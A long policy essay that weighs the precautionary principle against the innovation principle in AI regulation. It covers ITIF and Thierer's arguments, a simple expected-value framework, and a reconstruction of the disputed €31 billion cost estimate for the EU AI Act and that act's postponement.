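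The proposals for reviewing algorithms are more serious. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted a national board to audit and license "major" algorithms. The lawyer Andrew Tutt wanted an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Castro and McLaughlin replied that it is hard to say which algorithms are major, that most algorithms do things like recommend films, and that existing regulators can already do the job. They cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees software that detects diabetic eye disease. But the FDA requires many medical products to pass a review before they can be sold, which is close to what Tutt wanted. Castro and McLaughlin therefore seem to accept requiring proof in advance when a mistake could blind someone.

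Several of the eleven policies have little to do with precaution. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, suggested temporary permits for self-driving trucks because it expected the trucks to work and put drivers out of a job. That may be bad economics, but it is not a response to scientific uncertainty. None of the eleven was written to deal with superintelligence. The closest is the proposed ban on autonomous weapons. Campaigners feared these weapons would make wars larger and faster. Castro and McLaughlin answered that a ban would slow AI research, since the military has often paid for technology that civilians later use. This is a real drawback of a ban, but it doesn't address the campaigners' fear about war.

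The ten harms in the title fall into three groups. Four concern the technology: slower and costlier development, less innovation, lower quality, and less adoption. Three concern consumers, who get fewer options, higher prices, and worse service. The other three concern the country, which loses economic growth, social benefits, and competitiveness and security.

The best evidence against the precautionary principle concerns the quality of AI systems. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on the records of 700,000 patients, and it learned to predict diseases that doctors find hard to foresee, including schizophrenia. Its developers could check whether its predictions came true but had difficulty explaining individual predictions. A law that allowed only explainable systems might therefore forbid a more accurate system and leave patients with a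 less accurate one.

Other examples fit less well. The legal software firm LawGeex tested its AI against 20 lawyers on five non-disclosure agreements. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average and scored 85 percent for accuracy, while the software took 26 seconds and scored 94 percent. Castro and McLaughlin used this result to argue that a right to human review would be wasteful. But the European rule they meant covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and checking a contract for risky clauses usually has no such effect.

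The harms also overlap. If a city bans delivery robots, the ban counts as less adoption, fewer options and higher prices, though these are largely the same loss. Many of the large numbers also measure what AI might be worth rather than how much of that value a policy would destroy. PricewaterhouseCoopers predicted that AI could raise world output by 14 percent by 2030, but a consent rule for face scans in Illinois would put only a tiny part of that at risk.

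### The nuclear exception

Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution "makes sense" for some technologies, such as nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic".

Nuclear power gets special treatment because a serious reactor accident, though very unlikely in any given year, could be so destructive. A person who fears superintelligence could therefore accept the whole framework, oppose all eleven policies, and still want precaution for the most advanced AI. The innovation principle can't settle the matter because it rests on the assumption that risks are modest and reversible, which the two sides disagree about. The main question is whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as a nuclear accident or worse, and how likely that is.

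Elon Musk had argued almost exactly this in 2017, when he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" and "a rare case" in which regulation should come before the harm. He was asking for an exception much like the one Castro and McLaughlin make for nuclear power.

The report said Musk was "completely wrong" and quoted two experts. Max Versace, head of the robotics company Neurala, said an AI scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as someone was to accidentally build the space station out of Lego. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, had written in 2015 that a sentient AI subduing mankind with a robot army had "no chance of coming to pass".

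Versace and Domingos knew the field, but two confident quotations are weak evidence that the probability is practically zero. When the possible harm is this large, the probability has to be very low to justify dismissing the risk. Versace's comparison is about an accident, but companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build general AI on purpose. Domingos was rejecting a film plot with a sentient AI and an army of robots. Nick Bostrom's argument requires neither, and Castro and McLaughlin don't answer it.

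Castro and McLaughlin could have made a better case that AI doesn't belong in the same class as nuclear power. Physicists understood how reactors fail, and Chernobyl had shown the consequences, but in 2019 nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped human control and done great damage. If speculation were enough to put a technology in the nuclear class, opponents of any invention could put it there by imagining a large enough disaster. Castro and McLaughlin's own example of the danger is genetically modified food, which several governments banned even though scientists almost unanimously consider it safe. They cite research suggesting that delays in approving such crops led to thousands of deaths from malnutrition in Africa.

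It is reasonable to demand some evidence of danger before treating AI like nuclear power. But that is also a reason to look for the evidence, and developers have less incentive to do so if the law presumes their products safe.

### Permissionless innovation and its exceptions

Adam Thierer, whose work Castro and McLaughlin cite, had been making a closely related argument for years. Permissionless innovation, as he defines it, gives way only when someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. In a talk published as Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer gave five claims that support this default:

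1. Innovation is the most important determinant of human well-being in the long run.
2. People learn a great deal from trial and error.
3. Restrictions should be a last resort.
4. Policy should rest on evidence of concrete harm and not on hypothetical worst cases.
5. When government does have to act, flexible remedies after the fact are almost always better than rigid controls in advance.

Thierer and a co-author applied the idea to AI in *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, published in Communications of the ACM. They argued that regulators overlook the harm caused by delay. When a new drug kills people, everyone knows about it, but few people notice the patients who die waiting for approval. By their account, the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, caused up to 15,000 deaths. They made the same argument about driverless cars. A model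 from the Mercatus Center suggested that a regulatory delay of 5 percent could lead to 15,500 additional road deaths, and a delay of 25 percent to 112,400.

The argument that delay causes deaths is the strongest on the institutes' side, because those deaths are as real as any others. But the figures for self-driving cars assume that the cars will be much safer than human drivers, which testing is partly meant to establish. A full count would also include the harm that delay prevented. The FDA kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

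Like Castro and McLaughlin, Thierer allows exceptions, but his differ from theirs. The *Communications* article lists cases that may need control, including "killer robots" and other existential threats, and police use of profiling software. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer went further and called precaution "the right default" for autonomous weapons. Castro and McLaughlin had listed a ban on those weapons among unwise policies. Yet Thierer describes permissionless innovation and ITIF's innovation principle as two names for one idea. If so, accepting that idea does not settle how to handle one of the most dangerous uses of AI.

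Under Thierer's general test, the most extreme controls should apply only to harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The result depends on how the "or" is read. If a harm must meet every condition, superintelligence fails the test, since few people would call the danger both immediate and highly probable. If one condition is enough, the test would clearly allow extreme controls on superintelligence, but also on cars.

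Even nuclear power is a disputed example. In the same essay, Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear technology, so engineers lost the chance to make it cheaper and better through practice. Thierer still accepts some limits on nuclear technology. But if Hall is right, precaution may have done damage in the case where Castro and McLaughlin defend it.

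A more recent version of the argument comes from legal scholarship. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson argued that legislators should mostly leave new technology to the common law, the general rules on matters such as negligence and contract that judges adapt from case to case. One of his reasons is that large technology companies tend to shape the special rules meant to restrain them, which is a good warning for anyone drafting an AI law. But lawsuits usually come after an injury, and they work only if somebody is left to sue and the defendant can pay. Neither condition would hold in a catastrophe on the scale Musk described.

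### Strong precaution and weak precaution

Some academics think the opposition between the two approaches is a caricature. Rosner and Bakir (2021) compared them in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, written for a British research network. According to Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they found that some policymakers were presenting precaution as little better than Luddism to advance a neoliberal and libertarian agenda. They urged officials to use the language of precaution openly and to reject "the false choice of innovation versus regulation". They cited the draft EU law on AI as evidence that a government can have both. The draft banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but relied on voluntary codes and transparency for many other systems.

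The complaint is partly right, because Castro and McLaughlin do argue mainly against the most rigid version of precaution. But Tutt's proposal comes close to that version, so they did not invent it. The charge of libertarianism also fits ITIF badly, since it supports industrial strategy. Rosner and Bakir's side also caricatures its opponents, by claiming that permissionless innovation treats regulation as "the enemy of innovation". Thierer had said in his 2017 talk that most defenders of the term mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and he conceded that precaution also takes many forms. *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020), a review of four approaches to governing new technology, found that permissionless innovation had far more in common with "responsible innovation", a school that is usually friendlier to oversight, than its reputation suggests.

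The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments facing such a threat should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The declaration does not specify who must prove what.

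The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, is much stronger. It covers any threat to health or the environment, however small, does not require measures to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Some campaigners go further and would forbid a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Few technologies could pass that test, and many that people use every day would fail it.

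The innovation principle also ranges from weak to strong. In its weak form, it requires governments to count the benefits people lose when a rule blocks a useful technology. In its strong form, those benefits always take priority. Castro and McLaughlin's definition, with its guardrails and case-by-case rules, is close to the weak form. But in their conclusion, they want American policymakers to "thoroughly reject" precaution, which is much closer to the strong form.

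### Counting both kinds of error

A government deciding about an uncertain technology can make two mistakes. It can block something good or allow something harmful. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for problems such as deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft, provides a rule for weighing the two. The government should block the technology when

strength of evidence > (chance it is safe ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)

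The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were safe. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 percent before anyone looks at the evidence, and a wrongful approval is as bad as a wrongful ban. The right-hand side is then 99 × 1 = 99, so the government should block the technology only on very strong evidence of harm. If a wrongful approval is instead 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold drops to 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1, and the government should block the technology unless the evidence favours safety by more than ten to one.

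The second result is weak precaution, under which officials should not wait for certainty before they act, because so much is at stake. If blocking the technology is by far the worse mistake, the same formula gives the weak innovation principle, and officials should not wait for certainty before allowing it. When neither mistake is far worse, they should watch and collect evidence. A government can hold both weak principles without contradicting itself, because each is the same calculation with different numbers. The strong forms are incompatible because each treats one of the mistakes as infinitely bad, so no evidence can change the answer.

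The rule is hard to apply, partly because the consequences of a mistake depend on the measure in question. Requiring an unnecessary month of tests does much less harm than imposing an unnecessary ban. The consequences are also very hard to list for a general-purpose AI model, which people can use for almost anything. And if people don't trust the evidence at all, they can rely only on their prior beliefs and their estimates of the consequences. This may be part of why the AI debate is so polarised.

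A small example shows how much depends on whether a harm can be undone. All the figures are illustrative. A new AI system would bring benefits worth 100, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is harmful. A ban is worth zero, since it prevents both the benefits and the harm. Suppose first that operators can notice the harm early and stop it after damage of 200. Allowing the system is then worth

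100 − (0.01 × 200) = 98

Now suppose the harm is irreversible. If it stops at 2,000, allowing the system is worth 100 − 20 = 80, which is still better than a ban. If it reaches 50,000, allowing the system is worth 100 − 500 = −400, which is worse than a ban. A ban becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds 10,000.

The government could also wait for a year of testing. Suppose this reduces the benefits from 100 to 95 but shows for certain whether the system is harmful. The system has a 99 percent chance of being safe and released, and otherwise the government blocks it, so waiting is worth 0.99 × 95, or about 94.

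| | Harm stopped early (200) | Irreversible but limited harm (2,000) | Irreversible and very large harm (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 98 | 80 | −400 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 94 | 94 | 94 |

Testing is slightly worse than immediate release when operators can stop the harm, and better in both irreversible cases. In the middle column, testing is the best option even though immediate release is already better than a ban. The test doesn't have to be perfect, since waiting would still be worth about 44 in the last column if it missed one harmful system in ten. But a year of paperwork that produced no information would bring only a loss, lowering the value in the middle column from 80 to 75. The institutes usually have this sort of delay in mind.

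If the possible harm has no upper limit, comparing expected losses can't show whether the government should ban the system. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, which seems to justify a ban. But a ban might also carry a tiny chance of unlimited loss, for instance if the system would have helped to stop a plague that kills everyone. Both choices would then have an infinite expected loss. People who argue from extinction therefore do better to use a very large but finite loss and a probability they can defend.

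Castro and McLaughlin in effect put almost all AI in the left-hand column, while Musk put advanced AI in the right-hand one. Thierer's point that only experimentation reveals many faults is a good argument for technologies in the left-hand column, but for those in the right-hand column the experiment itself could be the disaster. An obvious compromise is to experiment on a small scale, as Castro and McLaughlin suggest by recommending pilot programmes. These work well for a delivery robot, which can spend a month on one street, but less well for a general AI model that anyone can copy once its developer publishes it.

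### Both principles in Brussels

Castro and McLaughlin associate the precautionary principle with Europe, citing a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament said that AI and robotics research should follow it. But the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, already had an innovation principle. An industry group had promoted the idea since 2013. According to Renda, Dell’Aquila and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of the state of play of the innovation principle*, the Commission added it to its toolbox for preparing laws in 2016. In April 2018, ten months before the ITIF report, the Commission said in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) that it would apply the innovation principle to any new rules on AI. That December, some members of the Parliament proposed amendments to remove the principle from the legislation for the EU's research programme, and the trade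 association DIGITALEUROPE (2018) urged their colleagues to reject them.

The European Commission's principle shares a name with ITIF's but is a much weaker form that leaves precaution in place. The Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* explains that officials must consider the effects on innovation when they prepare a law, while "upholding Europe's rigorous standards". They might ask companies about obstacles, give a rule an expiry date, or provide for a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act includes such sandboxes.

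The precaution that European regulators apply to advanced AI is also mostly weak. The best evidence is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model among the risks.

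Companies that sign the code recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. In the text, this means only that they should consider where the technology is heading, as well as what it can already do, when they identify risks. They also agree that safety measures should be proportionate to the risk, and that a cheaper method deserves recognition if it proves at least as safe.

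One part of the code is closer to the strong form. Before releasing a model, its developer must assess the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. So the company that wants to sell a model must show that it is safe enough. But the company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it doesn't have to prove that the risk is zero. The agency Tutt proposed would have been much stricter. The AI Act's outright bans are also stricter, but they cover particular practices and don't stop anyone from developing advanced AI.

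ITIF has not softened its position. In its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025), ITIF complained that considering the innovation principle was voluntary and that the European Parliament was barely aware of it. ITIF wanted the principle to replace precaution as the guide for digital regulation, and suggested writing it into the EU's founding treaty. The Commission proposed the European Innovation Act on September 9, 2026. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes new European Innovation Act* (2026), the proposal concentrates on helping innovative companies raise money and grow across borders, which falls far short of the treaty change ITIF suggested.

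ITIF was right that precaution has a place in European AI policy, but its description of the principle as a call for rules "even when there is no evidence of harm" omits the proportionality that the code's signatories accept. ITIF also said that precautionary laws such as the AI Act raise companies' costs and delay their products. In 2021, while the act was still a draft, its Center for Data Innovation had tried to estimate those costs.

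## The 2021 estimate of what the EU AI Act would cost

The 2019 report had large figures for what AI might be worth but few for what precaution would cost. In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft AI Act, a precautionary measure. That July, Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. He added in the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that the cost would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

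The €31 billion is roughly seven times what the study behind it supports.

### Where the inputs came from

The draft Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses outright and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It therefore dealt mainly with safety and unfair decisions, not superintelligence.

The Commission had paid the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to study what these duties would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed a typical AI system would cost €170,000 to develop. They then used standard tables of staff time to price five duties for a company not already doing any of them. The cheapest was checking the training data, at €2,763, and the most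 expensive was making the system robust and accurate, at €10,733. Together, the five would cost €29,277, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

To get from one system to a whole economy, they in effect used this formula:

cost of the law = spending on AI × (€29,277 ÷ €170,000) × share of AI that the duties cover

Only the ratio of the two euro figures matters, so it makes little difference whether a typical system really costs €170,000. To estimate spending, they took two commercial forecasts of the world AI market and assumed that Europe would account for 22 percent. This gave European spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 of €79 billion on the lower forecast and €182 billion on the higher one. They also assumed that 10 percent of AI would be high-risk.

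### Rebuilding the €31 billion

Mueller's total appears if one takes the higher forecast and applies the duties to all AI:

€182 billion × 0.172 × 1 = €31.3 billion

The same calculation for 2025 alone gives €11.4 billion, rather than the €10.9 billion Mueller published, but the Commission and CEPS both reconstructed his estimate this way. Changing one input at a time shows which input affects the total most.

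| Input changed | Cost, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | €31.3 billion |
| Companies get credit for work they would do anyway | €24.2 billion |
| Lower market forecast | €13.6 billion |
| Duties cover 35 percent of AI | €11.0 billion |
| Duties cover 10 percent of AI | €3.1 billion |

The share of AI covered matters most by far. Mueller agreed, saying in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk."

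The last row is still not quite a fair comparison because it leaves out the cost of certification. Renda and colleagues expected an outside examination to add €16,800 to €23,000 per system. Their yearly figures for Europe, including certification and excluding the cost of work that companies would do anyway, total about €4.4 billion over the five years. They did not count outside legal advice or the cost of reaching the market late, so the true figure could be higher.

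The predicted fall in investment is less well supported. The "almost 20 percent" looks like the 17 percent rounded up, but the 17 percent is a surcharge, not a fall in spending. If AI costs 17 percent more, a company with a fixed budget gets about 15 percent less AI but invests the same amount of money. It might also drop the project, and then investment would fall by more. A forecast needs evidence about how companies respond, which Renda and colleagues did not estimate. And if the duties cover a tenth of AI, the average surcharge across all AI is only 1.7 percent. Mueller missed this, and a headline at the legal news service DataGuidance, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, also described the figure as a share of total AI investment costs.

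### The reply from CEPS and the Center's answers

CEPS responded in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, which called the €31 billion estimate grossly exaggerated. The paper said Mueller had applied the 17 percent to all AI, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission put at 5 to 15 percent of the total. It also said he had ignored the work that companies do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate. The paper accepted that reasonable people could argue for higher or lower costs than its own estimates.

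CEPS was defending its own work for a paying client, and some of the Center's critics were no more neutral. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist". Anyone can still check the multiplication, regardless of who paid for it.

Mueller defended his estimate, telling Tech Monitor that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. He was right that the figure was arbitrary, since Renda and colleagues themselves called the actual proportion "unknown". But even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, the total would be €11 billion, about a third of what he had published. The draft also did not treat whole sectors as high-risk. In education, as CEPS pointed out, it covered software that assesses students or decides who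 is admitted, but not a school's timetabling program.

He had a sharper answer about the work that companies do anyway. If they already make their systems safe, he said, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place." The Commission replied that it could not leave people's rights and safety to the good will of companies. Both arguments have some merit. The law adds no costs or public benefits when a company already meets the standard, so an analyst who leaves that company out of the costs should also leave it out of the benefits.

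In December the Center tried another argument. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) showed that the draft defined AI so broadly that it covered much ordinary software. For example, a school's spreadsheet macro that checks whether an applicant's postcode lies in its catchment area would be a high-risk AI system under the draft, because it uses logic and helps to decide who gets a place. This was the Center's best reply, but it was a reason to fix the definition and did not account for the missing €20 billion or more. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a narrower definition, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Center can't take sole credit for that change, because Renda and colleagues had counted at least 37 submissions to an earlier consultation that already called the Commission's definition too broad.

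Later evidence suggests that the 10 percent figure was too low. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study by the German research body appliedAI Institute, sorted 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest product and reported a high-risk share significantly above the Commission's assumption. The study measured the share of start-ups, not of spending, and counting each firm by its riskiest product pushes that share up. But if the true share were 20 percent, the duties would cost €6.3 billion on the higher forecast, twice the figure for 10 percent.

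### The cost to a small firm

Mueller's claim about small businesses was much closer to the evidence. He wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits.

Most of the money would go on a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for building and checking products. Renda and colleagues took their figures from an expert on health software at Philips, who estimated that a company of 100 people with no such system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and get a product approved, then €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of the range plus the first year's maintenance is €401,450, which is evidently the source of Mueller's €400,000.

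He had applied it to a firm of up to 50 people, though, and the study had a separate estimate for that size.

| Firm of 50 people, first year | Cost | Share of a €1 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| No quality management system yet | €216,000 to €319,000 | 22 to 32 percent |
| System already in place | €159,000 to €202,000 | 16 to 20 percent |

These costs are still heavy. The Commission said that a firm starting from nothing would be a "truly exceptional case", because most already had such systems under product safety law. Mueller replied that this only showed how the Act would favour established companies over new ones. The study supports him on this point, since Renda and colleagues warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market. They also reported that most experts at their workshop thought the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. A report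 about start-ups would have been harder to attack than one about the whole economy, but its headline figure would have been smaller.

### What a price leaves out

In his report, Mueller presented cost as the problem, attributed it to the Commission's long list of duties, and gave a monetary estimate as evidence. He proposed relying on existing laws against discrimination and on "algorithmic accountability", which his colleagues had proposed in 2019. He said he did not oppose all regulation but saw "no urgent need to rush".

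Cost alone can't show whether a law is worth having, since even one that costs €31 billion may prevent enough harm to justify it. Renda and colleagues had also reviewed the harms, and found bias and discrimination to be perhaps the most widely documented. They did not estimate these in euros, which is hard to do for harms such as an unfair refusal of a university place. The public argument therefore included a large estimate of the law's costs but no estimate of its benefits. The Commission complained that Mueller ignored benefits such as legal certainty and public trust. He replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI companies, and he had little to refute because the Commission had not estimated the benefit of greater trust.

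### Where the figures went

The estimate spread quickly. ITIF posted a news story on its own site, headlined *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021). Carvill's *AI investing set to take a hammer blow?* reported the estimate to investors. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) was hostile and told readers to check who sits on a think tank's board before trusting its reports, but it also repeated the €31 billion figure.

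In March 2022 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment of the law's costs in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). He cited the figures for sectors and small firms (the 35 percent of the economy, the €400,000 and the 40 percent of profits) but not the €31 billion, and he didn't mention the Center. His sentence about the 35 percent follows Mueller's explanation to Tech Monitor almost word for word, so it very probably came from the Center, directly or through someone else. He also asked good questions that don't depend on the Center's arithmetic, such as why the Commission had left out legal fees.

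The €31 billion total reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). She asked for the high-risk duties to be postponed and warned of a 20 percent fall in AI investment and a loss of up to 40 percent of small firms' profits, but gave no source for either figure. The €31 billion appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written. In the text, she put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. Over five years, that would be about half the headline figure.

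By then, the five years covered by Mueller's estimate had ended without the high-risk duties ever applying. Renda and colleagues had assumed that the law would take effect in 2022. Some other parts of the Act began to apply in 2025, and companies no doubt spent something on preparing, but companies could not have incurred most of the costs Mueller predicted.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

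The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to July 24, nine days before the original deadline.

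Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into products such as lifts and toys has until August 2, 2028. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the same package also tightens the Act by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The European Commission gave mostly practical reasons for its proposal. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would certify products, and the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy, and a company needs a standard to know how accurate its system must be. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, had warned that most of the roughly 35 planned standards would be finished only in late 2025 or early 2026. A company may need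 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard.

There was also political pressure in this direction. *Implementing the AI Act* (Meyers, 2024) traced the Commission's new enthusiasm for simpler rules to influential reports on Europe's weak economy by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Draghi later called for the high-risk rules to be suspended. Worry about the cost of regulation was clearly part of this, and the Center, like many companies and trade associations, had been encouraging that worry since 2021. Bonefeld-Dahl's article uses figures that match the Center's to argue for a postponement, but it came out four months after the Commission proposed one.

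## The 2023 reports that called fear of AI a tech panic

Few people outside the industry gave AI much thought in 2021, when ITIF estimated the cost of the AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring newspapers were running stories about whether AI would end humanity. Several of the institutes responded with an older theory, that people have exaggerated fears of a new technology until they get used to it. In May 2023 the Center for Data Innovation used this theory to advise legislators not to write rules for generative AI (software that produces text, images or music on request) until the fear had passed. The theory fits the history of novels and films fairly well, but legislators can't use it to tell a false alarm from a true one while there is still time to act.

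### From moral panic to technopanic

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the classic account of "moral panics" in 1972. In a moral panic, the press crudely stereotypes some group or event as a threat to society, and politicians, bishops and experts condemn it. A panic may change the law or survive only in folklore. In 2008 Alice Marwick wrote about "technopanics" in an essay on the fear of sexual predators on the social network MySpace. She thought technopanics concern new media, treat young people's use of these media as a sickness, and end in attempts to control the young people or the companies.

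Adam Thierer took up the word in a 2009 article for the American Legislative Exchange Council. Mercatus later released an 80-page paper by Thierer, which he announced in a Technology Liberation Front post, *new paper* (2012). A law journal published the final version a year later.

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) set out how an appeal to fear works. The speaker describes a frightening outcome, says that some action will cause it, and concludes that nobody should take that action. His main example was the claim that violent video games make children violent. He asked whether the evidence showed more than a correlation, whether something else in the child's life explained the violence, whether all children react alike, and whether parents could deal with the problem without a ban. These are good questions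 to ask about any warning. But he also called such arguments logical fallacies, which goes too far, because a sound warning, such as a label telling people not to drink bleach, has the same structure.

He borrowed the term "threat inflation" from the study of foreign policy, where it means an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

Thierer was more cautious than some later writers about how panics end. He suggested that a new fear might crowd out the old one, the media might get bored, or people might adapt, and he left the question to future study. He also placed society's possible responses on a scale from adaptation, which is how people deal with hammers, to prohibition, which he thought may be right for uranium in private hands.

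ITIF described tech panic, an existing idea, as a cycle. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn published "The Privacy Panic Cycle" in September 2015, and by January 2018 Robert Atkinson was applying the cycle to AI in testimony.

### The four stages

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published on May 1, 2023, Grady and Castro applied the 2015 cycle to generative AI. They divided the rise and fall of fear into four stages, with a turning point at the end of each of the first three.

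| Stage | What happens | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting Beginnings | Only inventors and specialists know the tool, and critics start to warn about it | "Point of panic": the public and press accept the warnings |
| Rising Panic | Fear spreads to politicians, threatened industries and the news | "Height of hysteria": only the most extreme claims get attention |
| Deflating Fears | People use the tool and like it, with occasional small scares | "Point of practicality": society has absorbed the tool and stops believing the critics |
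| Moving On | The old fears look silly, and the critics turn to something newer | The cycle starts again |

Their evidence is three histories from the creative industries. Monks who copied books by hand disliked the printing press from the start, but the worst fear came in the nineteenth century, when printing became cheap. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides and runaway boys, and one reported that an 11-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a novel. In the early 1950s, a newspaper complained that many British children could not read properly.

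The composer John Philip Sousa, alarmed by recorded sound, predicted in 1906 that singing would "no longer be a fine accomplishment". In the 1920s headlines blamed jazz for murder, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. The American musicians' union banned its members from making records in 1942. Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, said in 1916 that the cinema was largely responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency, but in 1932, when he held the post again, he said it prevented more crime than it caused.

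Grady and Castro argue that four forces drive every tech panic: elites who dislike cheap culture, industries that fear competition, "antitech crusaders", and news media that profit from drama. They add that many alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts money. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. His non-profit received nearly $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, between 2016 and 2020.

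The reports placed generative AI late in the Rising Panic stage of the tech panic cycle. In ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, Castro told policymakers to "remain calm". The report advised them to hold off on all new rules aimed at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle, and then to target only actual harms.

The most convincing parts of the report are its corrections of particular claims, which are useful whether or not fear of technology moves in cycles. Vice had reported that AI would affect the jobs of 80 percent of American workers. The study it cited made a much weaker claim, estimating that about 80 percent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. A digital-rights group had accused Microsoft of training a voice generator on users' private calls, but the company had used a public collection of recordings.

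### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute published its "pause letter" on March 22, 2023. The signatories called on AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

Grady and Castro called the more than 25,000 people who signed the letter "alarmists", and pointed out that Elon Musk had started a rival AI company within a month of signing. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but not of the others. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a study by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who interviewed early signatories and found that most did not expect an apocalypse. Many cared more about problems that AI was already causing, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of it. The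 number of signatures is therefore weak evidence either that experts feared extinction or that there was a panic about it.

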